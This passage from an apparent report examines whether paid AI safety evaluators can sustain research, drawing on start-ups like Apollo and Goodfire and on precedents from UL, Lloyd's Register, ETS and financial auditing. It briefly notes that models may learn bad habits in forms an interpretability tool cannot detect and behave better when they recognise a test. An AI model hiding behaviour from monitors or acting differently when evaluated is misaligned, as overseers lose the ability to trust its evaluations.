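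Hobbhahn cites almost the same defence as an example of motivated reasoning. He thinks it is sometimes true, but that founders will find it very hard to tell when. His own company, Apollo Research, plans to sell first to companies at the frontier of AI agents and then adapt its tools for a broader market. His list of drift scenarios includes a safety company that moves to ordinary business customers because there are too few AI developers to sustain it. Whether Apollo's expansion counts as drift will depend on how much its work for the broader market helps with more dangerous systems.

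Judd Rosenblatt, AE Studio's founder, worries about investors as well as customers. He concedes that safety start-ups may optimise for whatever appeals to investors, but hopes that investors who care about safety will think further ahead. Apollo has several such investors, who can give it more time but can't make customers buy work that improves safety.

### When safety work makes AI more capable

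A safety company can keep to its mission and still help developers build more capable models. Patronus created FinanceBench to measure how well models answer questions about companies' financial filings. The company now reports that all the major labs use the benchmark as an environment in post-training, when developers refine a model after its initial training. Developers can use a good test to see what to improve. That is welcome when the test measures honesty, provided the model becomes more honest and doesn't just learn the test, but much less welcome when it measures how well a model can carry out cyberattacks.

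Interpretability has a similar problem. Goodfire has proposed "intentional design", which uses interpretability tools during training to shape what a model learns from each piece of data. This could prevent bad habits and make training more efficient. But a model trained to score well on an interpretability tool may learn the same bad habits in a form the tool can't detect, which would also make the tool less useful for evaluation. Goodfire aims to avoid methods that work against what the model would learn from the training data, since it thinks many of those fail. It isn't yet clear whether this avoids the problem.

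Safety products can also increase demand for AI by making customers less nervous. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, model this with a formula for the value of an AI investment to a cautious buyer:

Risk-adjusted value = expected return − (risk aversion × uncertainty)

Uncertainty here means how widely the possible returns are spread, measured by their standard deviation. A buyer with a risk aversion of 1 would value a project with an expected return of $5 million and an uncertainty of $4 million at $1 million. An evaluation that halves the uncertainty raises that value to $3 million, so the buyer should be willing to pay up to $2 million for the evaluation. The buyer also becomes more likely to go ahead with the project. Tomei and colleagues see this as an advantage of market incentives, because companies get a financial reason to reduce risk. Their formula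 leaves out harm to other people unless someone adds it, and they don't claim that markets alone can protect the public.

A reader who was considering building safety monitors raised the concern with Hobbhahn that monitors would make AI more reliable, so companies would deploy more of it and building powerful models would become more profitable. The reply on Apollo's behalf was that monitors might well make commercial AI more useful but were unlikely to advance frontier capabilities, which hundreds of people already work on full-time. This is a reasonable answer about technical progress, but it doesn't fully address profits, because extra demand for AI pays for those people's work.

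### Keeping results secret

Research done under a paid contract helps the wider field only if the evaluator can share it. If the client forbids publication, the $4 million of contract research in the earlier example may still make one company's model safer, but other researchers can't use it.

Clients often have good reasons for secrecy. Monitoring products could collect many real cases of agents misbehaving, which safety researchers badly need, but those records may contain a customer's private code. The reader who questioned Hobbhahn thought there might be ways to share such cases without exposing customers, but no trivial ones. Publishing a weakness before the developer fixes it could also help attackers.

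A contract could let the evaluator publish its methods and overall results after a delay, while keeping customers' data and test questions still in use private. Apollo's published tests of monitoring systems suggest that developers will sometimes agree to similar terms. An evaluator that sells a secret method to many clients has less reason to ask for the right to publish.

### Research that nobody will buy

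Some safety research has no customer even if everyone in the market behaves well. Hobbhahn gives almost all theory as an example, including agent foundations, which studies mathematically what goals and decisions are. He thinks groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Alignment Research Center shouldn't be for-profit, because market pressure would be actively harmful, pushing them towards work that is easier to sell.

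Hobbhahn says much the same about AI governance. A consultancy might help companies or governments manage AI, but governance research is too hard to turn into a product. Other research could make a little money without ever growing fast enough to interest venture investors. He suggests doing that research in a nonprofit, a small consultancy or a loss-making division of a larger organisation.

Researchers have plenty of proposals for work of this kind that no customer pays for. The British government's Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries for its first round, according to UK AISI, and has announced 60 grantees. Many of the other proposals were presumably weak, but the fund probably turned down some good ones too, since it rejected more than nine in ten applicants.

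OpenAI gave that fund a grant of $7.5 million (£5.6 million) and did not commission a product. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains that the company wants to support independent research and conceptual approaches that people can pursue outside the leading labs. AI companies' profits can therefore support research that has no buyer, but only through gifts, which a company can stop making whenever it likes.

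Even investors in safety companies accept that the market has limits. Geoff Ralston's Safe AI Fund has backed Apollo and several other start-ups. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Ralston compares AI safety to cybersecurity, a $300 billion industry that made people willing to do business online. But Ralston expects some of the gravest dangers, including existential threats from misaligned systems, to need public investment and international cooperation. Much of the safety research in question is meant to address those dangers.

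### Which safeguards have faced a test?

Companies can try to prevent drift through their legal form, board, budget or mix of funders. None of these has yet faced a serious public test at an AI evaluator, so the best evidence comes from what has happened at AI developers.

Becoming a public benefit corporation gives outsiders little power to enforce the company's mission. In Delaware, where many American start-ups incorporate, generally only shareholders with at least 2% of a private company can sue over a failure to balance profit with the mission. One person who replied to Hobbhahn doubted that the status was worth having, since ordinary companies can also justify good deeds as serving their long-term interests. The founders of Fulcrum Research, another safety start-up, reported that no investor in their seed round cared that it was a public benefit corporation. That makes the status easy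 to adopt, but it may also mean that investors don't expect it to reduce their returns.

No public record shows an Apollo mission director opposing a profitable decision. The safeguard would be stronger if these directors, who hold a minority of board seats, could veto specific changes, such as selling training environments or cutting the research budget. Apollo says it is working on further governance mechanisms.

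OpenAI's original structure was much stronger on paper. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) describes a nonprofit parent with undisputed control, caps on what investors and employees could earn, and a legal framework that required managers to put safety before profit. In late 2024 OpenAI announced plans to overhaul this structure, and critics called on the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. The restructuring, completed in October 2025, let the nonprofit keep the power to appoint the company's board but removed the caps on returns.

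The safeguard therefore partly worked, in part because state officials have legal power over charities. No equivalent outsider oversees an evaluator that is a public benefit corporation with no nonprofit parent.

Anthropic, which is also a public benefit corporation, is a more encouraging case. In 2026 it refused a demand from the US Secretary of War to remove safeguards from its models, though refusing put a $200 million contract at risk. The contract was small for a company of Anthropic's size, and its leaders might have refused under any legal form.

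A separate research budget protects research only if managers can't take money from it. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control superintelligent AI. The team never received that much, and OpenAI disbanded it in 2024. Apollo separates its product team from its researchers, but it hasn't published a minimum research budget or said who could overrule a cut.

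Hobbhahn also suggests delaying the choice of legal form. A funder could pay for six months of exploration, and the money would become an investment if the team found a product or a donation if it didn't. Researchers then wouldn't have to invent a business case before they knew whether one existed. A few programmes already do something similar, though they can't help a company that drifts away from safety research years later.

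Mixed funding, which Apollo has, is easier to put in place and lets a company do work that customers won't pay for. But donations may replace the company's own spending. If a donor gives $3 million for research that the company would have paid for anyway, the gift adds $3 million to profits and nothing to research. Donors can reduce this risk by funding only work that has no buyer, or by requiring the company to keep up its own research spending and publish the figures.

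## Have other testing businesses funded safety research?

AI evaluators are too young for anyone to know whether their fees can support research for decades, but some testing businesses in other industries are more than a century old, and a few of them have paid for a lot of safety research. Underwriters Laboratories and Lloyd's Register have the clearest accounts. Both have nonprofit owners, and most of their research money comes from wealth that the businesses built up over a long time.

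### Underwriters Laboratories

In 1894 William Henry Merrill opened a laboratory above a fire patrol station in Chicago to test whether electrical products were safe. He had two employees, $350 of equipment and modest support from two groups of fire insurers, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. The laboratory became a nonprofit, Underwriters Laboratories (UL), in 1901 and published its first safety standard, for fire doors, in 1903. Its mark now appears on billions of products.

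The nonprofit ran the testing business itself for more than a century. In 2011 it spent $793 million, according to the tax data in Siviq's *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*. In 2012 it moved the testing into a company it owned, now UL Solutions, and its own spending fell to $24 million. Unlike a nonprofit, a company has shares to sell, so this change later allowed UL to turn part of its business into cash.

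In November 2021 the nonprofit split into UL Research Institutes, which does the research, and UL Standards & Engagement, which writes safety standards and owns the nonprofit side's shares in UL Solutions. A share prospectus from UL Solutions (2024) is the source for this history and most of the payments below, all of which went to UL Standards & Engagement.

| Date | Where the money came from | Amount before fees |
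|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Special dividend from UL Solutions | $200m |
| January 2022 | Special dividend | $1.6bn |
| December 2023 | Special dividend | $600m |
| April 2024 | First public sale of shares: 38.87m at $28 | $1.09bn |
| September 2024 | 23m shares at $49 | $1.13bn |
| December 2025 | 14.4m shares at $78 | $1.12bn |

According to UL Solutions, the September 2024 total includes 3 million extra shares bought by the banks running the sale. UL Solutions (2025) announced the December 2025 sale, in which the banks again bought extra shares.

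The payments total about $5.7 billion, far more than the testing business earns in a year. The January 2022 dividend alone was more than five times the company's 2022 profit, and the company took on $700 million of long-term debt that year, according to edgar.tools. UL therefore drew on decades of accumulated value and probably on some borrowing against future fees. Regular dividends are much smaller. In 2025 UL Solutions paid out only $104 million, on revenue of more than $3 billion and operating cash flow of $600 million, according to UL Solutions (2026). The nonprofit's share was roughly $70 million.

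Selling shares also means giving up their future dividends, as UL Standards & Engagement did when it sold about 31% of the company in 2024. It kept almost 96% of the votes because its remaining shares carry ten votes each, while the shares it sold carry one.

### How much of UL's money reaches research?

Underwriters Laboratories (2022) committed the first two dividends, which totalled $1.8 billion, to the work of its two nonprofits. Annual spending at UL Research Institutes rose from $45.7 million in 2020 to $110.2 million in 2024. Of the 2024 total, $68.6 million went to research and other programmes, including $9.3 million in grants, mostly to universities. The remaining $41.5 million went to management.

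That programme spending is about 2.5% of UL Solutions' annual revenue, based on its sales in the first half of 2024. This is below the 20% in the earlier example of an evaluator that treats research as an operating cost, but UL Solutions is large enough that 2.5% still pays for several research institutes.

UL Research Institutes earns almost nothing from customers. In 2024 it received $17,000 for services and $37.6 million from its investments. Its $1.1 billion in net assets worked much like an endowment, a fund invested so that an organisation can live off the returns. Its spending, minus the contributions it received, came to about 9% of those assets. Endowments typically pay out 4% or 5% a year, because a higher rate tends to shrink the fund once markets have a few bad years. This may be why UL Research Institutes created a senior post in July 2026 with responsibility for securing outside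 funding, an appointment reported in Fire and Safety Journal Americas' *UL Research Institutes names Elena Zinchenko Chief Program Development Officer* (2026).

Most of the money from the share sales seems to be in the other nonprofit, UL Standards & Engagement. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 shows that its assets rose from $2.1 billion to $4.5 billion, an increase close to what it raised from selling shares that year. The nonprofit paid only $530,526 in grants, although it also gave UL Research Institutes free services and facilities worth $22 million. It may release much more later, but so far research has received far less than the billions raised from UL's share sales.

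Some of UL's money pays for work on AI. UL Research Institutes set up a Digital Safety Research Institute in February 2022 to study the risks of AI and autonomous systems (UL Research Institutes, 2022). UL Research Institutes' *Truly Open Large Language Model Safety Partnership Launches* describes the institute's arrangement to attack current and forthcoming versions of OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute has also funded academic research through the Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence at Northwestern University. Northwestern received $2.6 million from UL Research Institutes in 2024, more than any other grantee, but the tax data don't separate AI from other subjects.

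UL doesn't appear to publish a budget for the digital institute. If UL's five research institutes shared the $68.6 million equally, the digital institute would get about $14 million a year, and it covers privacy and cybersecurity as well as AI. Still, this is a case of testing fees paying for AI safety research. The fees came mostly from manufacturers who wanted to sell lamps, cables and batteries, which shows that an endowment can fund research the original customers would not have bought.

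UL Solutions has started to sell AI assurance too. In March 2026 it issued its first certificates for AI products under the UL 3115 standard, for an energy-management system and a smart-building platform (UL Solutions, 2026). The makers of these products resemble UL's traditional customers much more than frontier developers do.

UL's structure creates a conflict of interest. UL Standards & Engagement owns shares in UL Solutions and writes standards that UL Solutions charges manufacturers to test against, so a new standard can raise the value of those shares. UL Solutions warns investors that looser testing requirements would hurt its business. If a research charity owned an AI evaluator, the charity's researchers would have a similar reason to emphasise the dangers the evaluator could test for.

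### Lloyd's Register

Lloyd's Register inspects ships and certifies that they meet its rules for construction and maintenance. It is separate from Lloyd's of London, the insurance market. The business is more than 260 years old and inspects over 9,000 ships a year. Demand is steady because shipowners will struggle to insure a ship or take it into port without a certificate from a recognised inspector.

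A charity, Lloyd's Register Foundation, owns the whole business. The business had trading income of £667.7 million in the year to June 2025, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history*. It passed £5.0 million to the charity, about 0.7% of that income, according to the foundation's *Report and financial statements 30 June 2025* (2025). The year before, it passed on £20.0 million, although its income was smaller.

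The payment fell by three-quarters even though business was good. Lloyd's Register won more new contracts than it had in over a decade, and it bought a maritime technology company, Ocean Technologies Group. The trustees let it keep money for improvements and acquisitions, and expect it to pay out more in the medium term. A research group that relied on each year's payment would have had to make drastic cuts, though keeping the money may well be sensible for a charity that plans to own the business for another century.

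The charity spent £25.2 million on charitable work, including £17.6 million in grants, only slightly less than the £25.9 million it spent the year before. It could do this because the business had given it a £206.4 million endowment in 2012, which had grown to £320.1 million. Investments brought in £8.0 million of income during the year, and the charity drew on its reserves for most of the rest. The £5.0 million from the business would have covered only a fifth of the charitable spending.

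Many of Lloyd's Register Foundation's projects have no obvious customer. It co-founded a fund that says it helped 92,000 fishers in its first year, supports a worldwide poll on how people experience risk, and has committed £15 million over ten years to a centre that collects evidence on what makes people safer. It also paid researchers at the University of Strathclyde to develop simple tools that help ferry operators reduce human error. In 2025/26 it awarded 96 grants worth £18.6 million, according to its *About us* page.

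The endowment doesn't fully protect the charity from trouble at the business. If the business became insolvent, the charity would have to pay up to £100 million into its pension scheme, nearly a third of the endowment. An AI evaluator's owner would do better to keep its research fund free of such guarantees, since the fund matters most when the evaluator is failing.

### Educational Testing Service

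Educational Testing Service (ETS) is the closest precedent for selling cognitive measurement, though it tests people rather than AI systems. It is an American nonprofit, founded in 1947, that owns the GRE, a test for graduate-school applicants, and the TOEFL, a test of English. It also administered the SAT for the College Board. Vals AI compares its own business to the SAT.

ETS had a commercial reason to fund research on measurement. Test-takers pass on questions to their friends, so a testing company has to keep writing new ones. The new questions may be harder or easier than the old ones, but universities need to compare scores from different years. Frederic Lord, a psychologist at ETS, helped develop item response theory to deal with problems like this. It puts people's ability and the difficulty of questions on the same scale. In a simple version:

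Chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Somebody whose ability matches a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. If the question is one unit easier, the chance is 73%. Once researchers have estimated each question's difficulty, they can compare two people who answered different questions. Another ETS psychologist, Samuel Messick, greatly influenced modern thinking on validity, including the construct validity that many AI benchmarks lack. ETS researchers published this work, and AI researchers now use item response theory to compare models that have taken different tests.

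This is the most encouraging precedent for AI evaluators, because the research was useful to everyone and the seller needed it anyway. But ETS could spread the cost over many tests. If research for the GRE cost $5 million a year, it would have added about $9 to the cost of each of the 532,826 tests taken in 2018–19. By 2023–24 the number of tests had fallen to 256,215, according to On EdTech's *Interesting Reads This Week* (2026), and the same research would have added almost $20 to each. An AI evaluator with ten customers would have to charge each of them $500,000 a year to fund the same research.

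GRE numbers fell because many graduate programmes stopped requiring the test. They had fallen to about 200,000 by 2024–25, according to Wall Street Journal figures in Colleges4us' *ETS Seeks to Sell GRE, TOEFL* (2026). ETS also lost its work administering the SAT. Whiteboard Advisors' *ETS downsizes again, recent acquisitions signal strategic shift* reports that contracts with the College Board had brought in about a third of ETS's revenue. It also counts five rounds of job cuts in five years. Inside Higher Ed reported that in one round ETS offered a buyout to every American employee with more than two years' service.

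*ETS to Sell or Find Investors for GRE, TOEFL* (Cheng, 2026) reported that in January 2026 ETS was looking for buyers or investors for the two tests and hoped to raise about $500 million. *ETS Mulls Selling Its Crown Jewels* (Byrne, 2026) said this could be the biggest upheaval in graduate admissions testing in decades. ETS has since agreed to absorb ACT, which runs the main rival to the SAT, so it remains committed to testing.

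ETS still has a research institute and describes its mission as "advancing the science of measurement". There appears to be no public figure for how much it spends on research or has cut. But when sales halve, researchers paid out of current sales are in a weaker position than UL's researchers. If ETS raised $500 million and invested all of it, it could spend about $20 million a year on research indefinitely. UL raised its money while its testing business was growing, which is a much better time to sell.

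### Car insurers and boiler owners

American car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in 1959 and still pay for its safety research, so the carmakers it tests are not charged. IIHS buys cars from dealers, crashes them and publishes the ratings. Customers read these ratings, and carmakers dislike losing good ones. In 2012 IIHS introduced a test in which only a quarter of the car's front hits a barrier. Only three of the first 11 luxury cars tested did acceptably well, and manufacturers redesigned many of their models.

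An insurer that paid for this research alone would also reduce its competitors' claims. Insurers avoid this public-good problem by paying together. They can also check whether the research works, because car crashes are common. IIHS found that drivers of cars with the best rating in its original frontal test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with the worst.

Insurers have started to cover AI risks too, but they have no comparable record of claims to learn from. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that AI risks can also be systemic and global, whereas car accidents are local. A car insurer expects thousands of small, mostly unrelated claims each year and can estimate how much a safer bumper would save in claims.

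Owners of dangerous machines started Germany's TÜV inspection associations. In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a brewery, killing one person and injuring several. More than 20 entrepreneurs responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers. The TÜV organisations grew out of it, and today they inspect cars and certify medical devices, among other things. Associations of this kind still own the big TÜV companies.

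Koivula and Tlaie see TÜV as a reason to build trusted AI assessors before a disaster. The example is slightly odd, because the boiler owners acted only after the explosion. They also had a strong interest in inspection, since an explosion would destroy their property and might kill their workers. But an AI developer would bear only a small part of the damage in the worst cases.

TÜV is evidence that inspection can last as a business, but weaker evidence that it funds research. This form of ownership also doesn't guarantee careful inspection. TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary certified a mining dam at Brumadinho as stable in 2018, and the dam collapsed a few months later, killing about 270 people.

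### Could an AI evaluator do the same?

UL Solutions had more than 80,000 customers in 2023, and its revenue excluding acquisitions fell by only 1.2% in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. Many of its customers need the tests before they can sell a product, so they pay even in bad years. Evaluators of frontier models have only a handful of possible customers, and few of those are required to buy anything. Even demand for a required test can disappear if someone else changes the rule, as when universities made the GRE optional.

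The older testing businesses also work on failures that people can count. If certified wiring keeps causing fires, insurers notice and the laboratory can improve its test. The AI accidents that worry safety researchers most have never happened, so an evaluator can't check its predictions against them. IIHS can also test a car without asking the manufacturer, while an AI evaluator needs the developer's permission to study a closed model's internals or to test it before release.

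AI tests also go out of date much faster. UL's standards body and its predecessors have written more than 1,400 standards that are still in use. Brundage and colleagues want the findings of AI audits to expire automatically as soon as the assumptions behind them stop holding. An evaluator will have to keep replacing its tests, much as ETS kept needing new questions, so it can't expect one good method to bring in income for decades.

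UL Research Institutes' endowment may be the hardest thing to copy. The evaluator in the earlier example makes $7.5 million in profit on $50 million in revenue. If it saved all of its profit every year and earned 5% on its savings, it would need about 44 years to build an endowment that large, which is longer than most people who want to fund AI safety research hope to wait.

Giving a research charity shares at the start would be quicker. A tenth of Goodfire was worth $125 million at the company's February 2026 valuation, and would have been worth $500 million at the $5 billion that an OpenAI manager proposed paying. A nonprofit that turns into a company, as Apollo Research did, could take some of the payment for its intellectual property in shares. Investors would have to accept a smaller stake, and the shares might end up worthless, but founders can give away a tenth of a young company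 far more easily than save a billion dollars.

UL probably funds research more because it has a nonprofit owner than because it does testing. SGS, Bureau Veritas and Intertek are larger than UL Solutions and sell similar services, but their owners are ordinary investors with no obligation to spend dividends on research. An AI evaluator that grew as large as any of these companies might fund little research beyond what it needed for its own services.

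The companies in this comparison are also the ones that lasted. UL and Lloyd's Register are easy to find because they publish accounts and histories of themselves, unlike laboratories that went bankrupt long ago. Even if only one testing business in fifty had ever funded serious research, these two would still look like a promising model. A fairer test would be to list every testing laboratory that opened in the 1890s and count how many ever paid for research that their customers hadn't ordered. Nobody seems to have done this.

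## What do financial auditing and credit rating show about being paid by the client?

UL and Lloyd's Register charge the companies whose products and ships they inspect, so failing a product or ship could lose them a customer. AI evaluators that sell to developers have the same conflict of interest. Researchers have studied it most closely in financial auditing and credit rating, where bankruptcies and defaults eventually reveal some of the mistakes.

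### How audits became compulsory

American companies that sell shares to the public must have independent accountants audit their accounts every year. Congress introduced the requirement after the stock market crash of 1929. The Securities Act of 1933 required audited accounts from companies offering new shares and let investors sue a negligent auditor. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 extended the requirement to the annual reports of companies listed on stock exchanges and created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to enforce it.

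Congress considered having government employees audit companies, as the SEC Historical Society's *The Richard C. Adkerson Gallery on the SEC Role in Accounting Standards Setting* recounts. Arthur Carter, who ran the accounting firm Haskins & Sells, told senators that private accountants were better equipped to do the work. When a senator asked who audited the accountants, Carter replied, "Our conscience." Congress chose private auditors and let each company select and pay its own.

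Auditors now have a large and dependable market. The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, PwC and KPMG) each have between 639 and 926 clients registered with the SEC, and together they have 51% of all such clients, according to Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Aandeel big four op Amerikaanse controlemarkt stabiel* (2026). This implies that about 6,000 companies have to buy an audit every year.

The law probably gets too much credit for the spread of company audits. *Public Company Auditing Around the Securities Exchange Act* (Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues, 2021) examined the annual reports of 1,528 companies. About 80% of public companies already had auditors in 1933, up from less than 30% in 1900, and the 1934 mandate added at most eight percentage points. Even before the SEC existed, companies tended to choose auditors with many clients, who depended less on any one of them. Investors seem to have wanted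 audits, so companies paid for them to attract investment. Few businesses that use AI hire independent assessors today, so an AI mandate would have to create much more of the demand itself.

In 1981, the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo proposed an influential theory of why an auditor might stay honest even though the client pays. She argued that an auditor who covers up for one client risks its reputation with all the others, so an auditor with many clients has a lot to lose. Arthur Andersen, once one of the five biggest accounting firms, should have been a good example.

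### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy-trading company, paid Andersen $25 million for its audit in 2000. It paid another $27 million for consulting, the Los Angeles Times (2002) reported. Together these fees came to $1 million a week.

In February 2001, Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They were worried that Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, was also earning money from a partnership that did business with Enron, but they decided to stay. According to Fox News (2015), Andersen estimated that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year and believed it could manage the risks. The following month, Andersen took Carl Bass off the account after Enron complained about him. Bass, an in-house accounting expert at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's methods.

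In October 2001 Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million and cut its shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion. It went bankrupt in December. By then Andersen's staff had destroyed many Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Andersen gave up its licences to audit public companies, and its rivals took over most of its business. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, when little of the firm remained.

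Enron provided less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, so by DeAngelo's reasoning Andersen should have been willing to lose it. But David Duncan, the partner in charge of the audit, had built his career on this one client. The partner who makes the crucial judgements can depend on a single client even when the firm has thousands.

It is harder to say how much the consulting mattered. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a wide belief that the combined fees, and Andersen's fear of losing them, contributed to accounts that overstated profits by $1.5 billion. But losing the $25 million a year for the audit alone would also have hurt. Rick Antle, an accounting professor at Yale, told the Los Angeles Times that there wasn't yet enough information to know whether the fees had influenced Andersen. He did describe the general problem, saying that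 "if you tell your client 'no' too many times, you don't have a client."

### When does it pay to soften a report?

Suppose an assessor expects $10 million in future fees from a client, and a harsh report would cut the chance of keeping that client by 40 percentage points. The harsh report then has an expected cost of $4 million. If the assessor softens the report and is found out, it would lose $20 million in lawsuits and lost business. At a 10% chance of exposure, softening has an expected cost of $2 million, so it is cheaper than the harsh report. At a 30% chance, the expected cost is $6 million, and the harsh report is cheaper. The expected costs are equal at 20%.

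The partner who writes the report may have different incentives from the firm. A partner with only one client could lose their career if that client leaves, while the whole firm would share the damage from a scandal. The partner might therefore benefit from softening the report even with a 30% chance of exposure.

A ban on fees that depend on the result, like the one in California's SB 813, is sensible, but it doesn't affect the $4 million in the example, because that money comes from future contracts. A developer can still pay in full for a harsh report and then hire someone else the next year.

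The calculation leaves out conscience, and many auditors would presumably refuse to soften a report for any amount of money. It still helps in understanding what Congress did after Enron, because most of the remedies change one of these numbers.

### The Sarbanes-Oxley remedies

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bans auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, designing financial computer systems and valuing assets. The SEC wrote the detailed rules in *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence* (2003). Auditors may still sell tax advice if the client's audit committee approves. If half of the $10 million in the example came from consulting, a ban would reduce the expected cost of a harsh report to $2 million, and softening the report would no longer be profitable once the chance of exposure rose above 10%.

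The Act also changed who hires the auditor. Each listed company must have an audit committee of directors who are independent of management. FindLaw's *SEC Adopts Final Rules Requiring Listing Standards for Audit Committee Independence and Powers* explains that this committee appoints, pays and oversees the auditor. The money still comes from the company, but the managers whose accounts are being examined can no longer fire the auditor themselves. If that reduced the 40 points in the example to 20, it would also halve the cost of a harsh report.

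Managers still have some influence. In 2025 the US audit regulator interviewed more than 250 audit committee chairs, who said informal discussions with management were a meaningful part of how they judge an auditor, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*.

The lead partner on an audit must hand over to a colleague after five years, though the company can keep the same firm indefinitely. Familiarity may make assessors lenient. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 factory audits in which inspectors were easier on suppliers they had inspected before. But the evidence on rotating audit partners is mixed. One study they cite found few benefits overall, although companies corrected their past accounts more often in the first two years after a change, which suggests that a new partner catches past errors.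 A new partner also has to learn the business from scratch. This could be a serious drawback in AI, where it might take months to understand a developer's systems.

The most ambitious remedy was a new regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It inspects audit firms, re-examines some of their audits, publishes the results and can fine firms or bar them from the business. Public companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory levy. The 2026 levy was $306 million, of which companies owed $280.3 million, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (2026). The roughly 6,000 companies owe less than $50,000 each on average, though the biggest pay far more and the smallest pay nothing. Companies can't withhold the money or choose a more lenient regulator. The PCAOB spends its fines on scholarships for accounting students,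 so it has no financial reason to impose them.

Inspection raises the chance of exposure, and it seems to improve audits. Raji and colleagues cite a study which found that auditors the PCAOB could inspect did better work than those it wasn't allowed to inspect, most of them foreign.

Auditors have tried to game the inspections too. KPMG hired staff from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits inspectors planned to examine. KPMG staff then reviewed some of those audits again before the inspectors arrived. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. AI evaluations have a similar problem, because models also behave better when they know which parts are the test.

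### Are American audits getting better?

In 2025 the PCAOB examined parts of 780 audits by 143 firms. Its main measure is the share of these audits in which the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The accounts in those audits may still have been correct. The figures below come from Jha (2026), *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*.

| Auditors | Deficient audits, 2024 | Deficient audits, 2025 |
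|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four US firms | 20% | 8% |
| US firms outside the global networks, over 100 clients | 52% | 18% |
| US firms outside the global networks, 100 clients or fewer | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US members of the global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |

These rates don't apply to audits in general, because inspectors choose most of their cases for being risky (Ho and Flook, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results for 2025*, 2026). Even so, it is sobering that almost a quarter of the audits examined fell short after more than twenty years of inspections. The rate was much higher for brokerage firms, where the PCAOB found faults in 66% of the audits it selected, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

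The Big Four's improvement in PCAOB inspections may be partly an illusion. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, a lawyer who worked for the PCAOB for 12 years, puts the odds that chance alone explains it at 1 in 14,000. EY's deficiency rate fell from 28% to 5% in one year, which EY credits to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Kramer suspects that the regulator has become more lenient. He notes that the reports came out months later than the year before, which might mean that somebody removed findings from the drafts. The process is confidential, and he admits that this is speculation.

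Jha's figures don't show whether audits improved or inspectors became more lenient. Smaller American firms also improved greatly, so any leniency wasn't limited to the Big Four. But non-US members of the global networks got slightly worse, which wouldn't be expected if inspectors had been more lenient with everyone. Audit regulators around the world also reported a small increase in problems in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. Some of the American improvement is probably real, since deficiency rates had been falling before the regulator's leadership changed.

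The US audit regulator, the PCAOB, has become weaker. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC, which appoints the PCAOB's board and approves its budget, then replaced all but one of the board's members. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor. In 2025 the PCAOB completed 28 disciplinary cases over audits before its previous chair left in July and only five afterwards, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board PCAOB Enforcement Activity*. In August 2026 the PCAOB announced plans to close the office that represents investors, according to Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026).

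Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reported in April that Logothetis wants inspectors to use audit firms' own assessments of which clients are risky. He also plans to focus more on firms' quality-control systems and less on individual audits, according to Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*. This could help inspectors find the causes of bad audits, but inspectors who review fewer audits are less likely to catch a particular auditor who softened a report.

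The PCAOB has approved a budget of $350 million for 2027, down from $362.1 million in 2026 and almost $400 million in 2025. The budget still needed SEC approval as of late November (Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). The levy protects the PCAOB from an individual company that dislikes its findings, but not from a government that wants it to do less.

### Bias without dishonesty

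The calculation above assumes that auditors know when they are softening a report. Don Moore, Philip Tetlock, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman argued in 2006 that most of them don't. Accounting involves many judgement calls, such as how much of the money customers owe will be paid. People tend to accept evidence for the answer that suits them and look for flaws in the rest. An auditor can therefore drift towards the client's view one small decision at a time while still feeling impartial, a process Moore and colleagues called "moral seduction".

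The best evidence for this comes from experiments. In one that Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Moore described in 2002, 139 professional auditors judged five ambiguous accounting cases. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half imagined working for somebody who did business with it. The first group was about 30% more likely to approve the accounts, even though no real client was at stake. In another experiment, people estimated a company's value on behalf of either its buyer or its seller. The researchers then paid them to give accurate private estimates, but these still favoured the side they had worked for.

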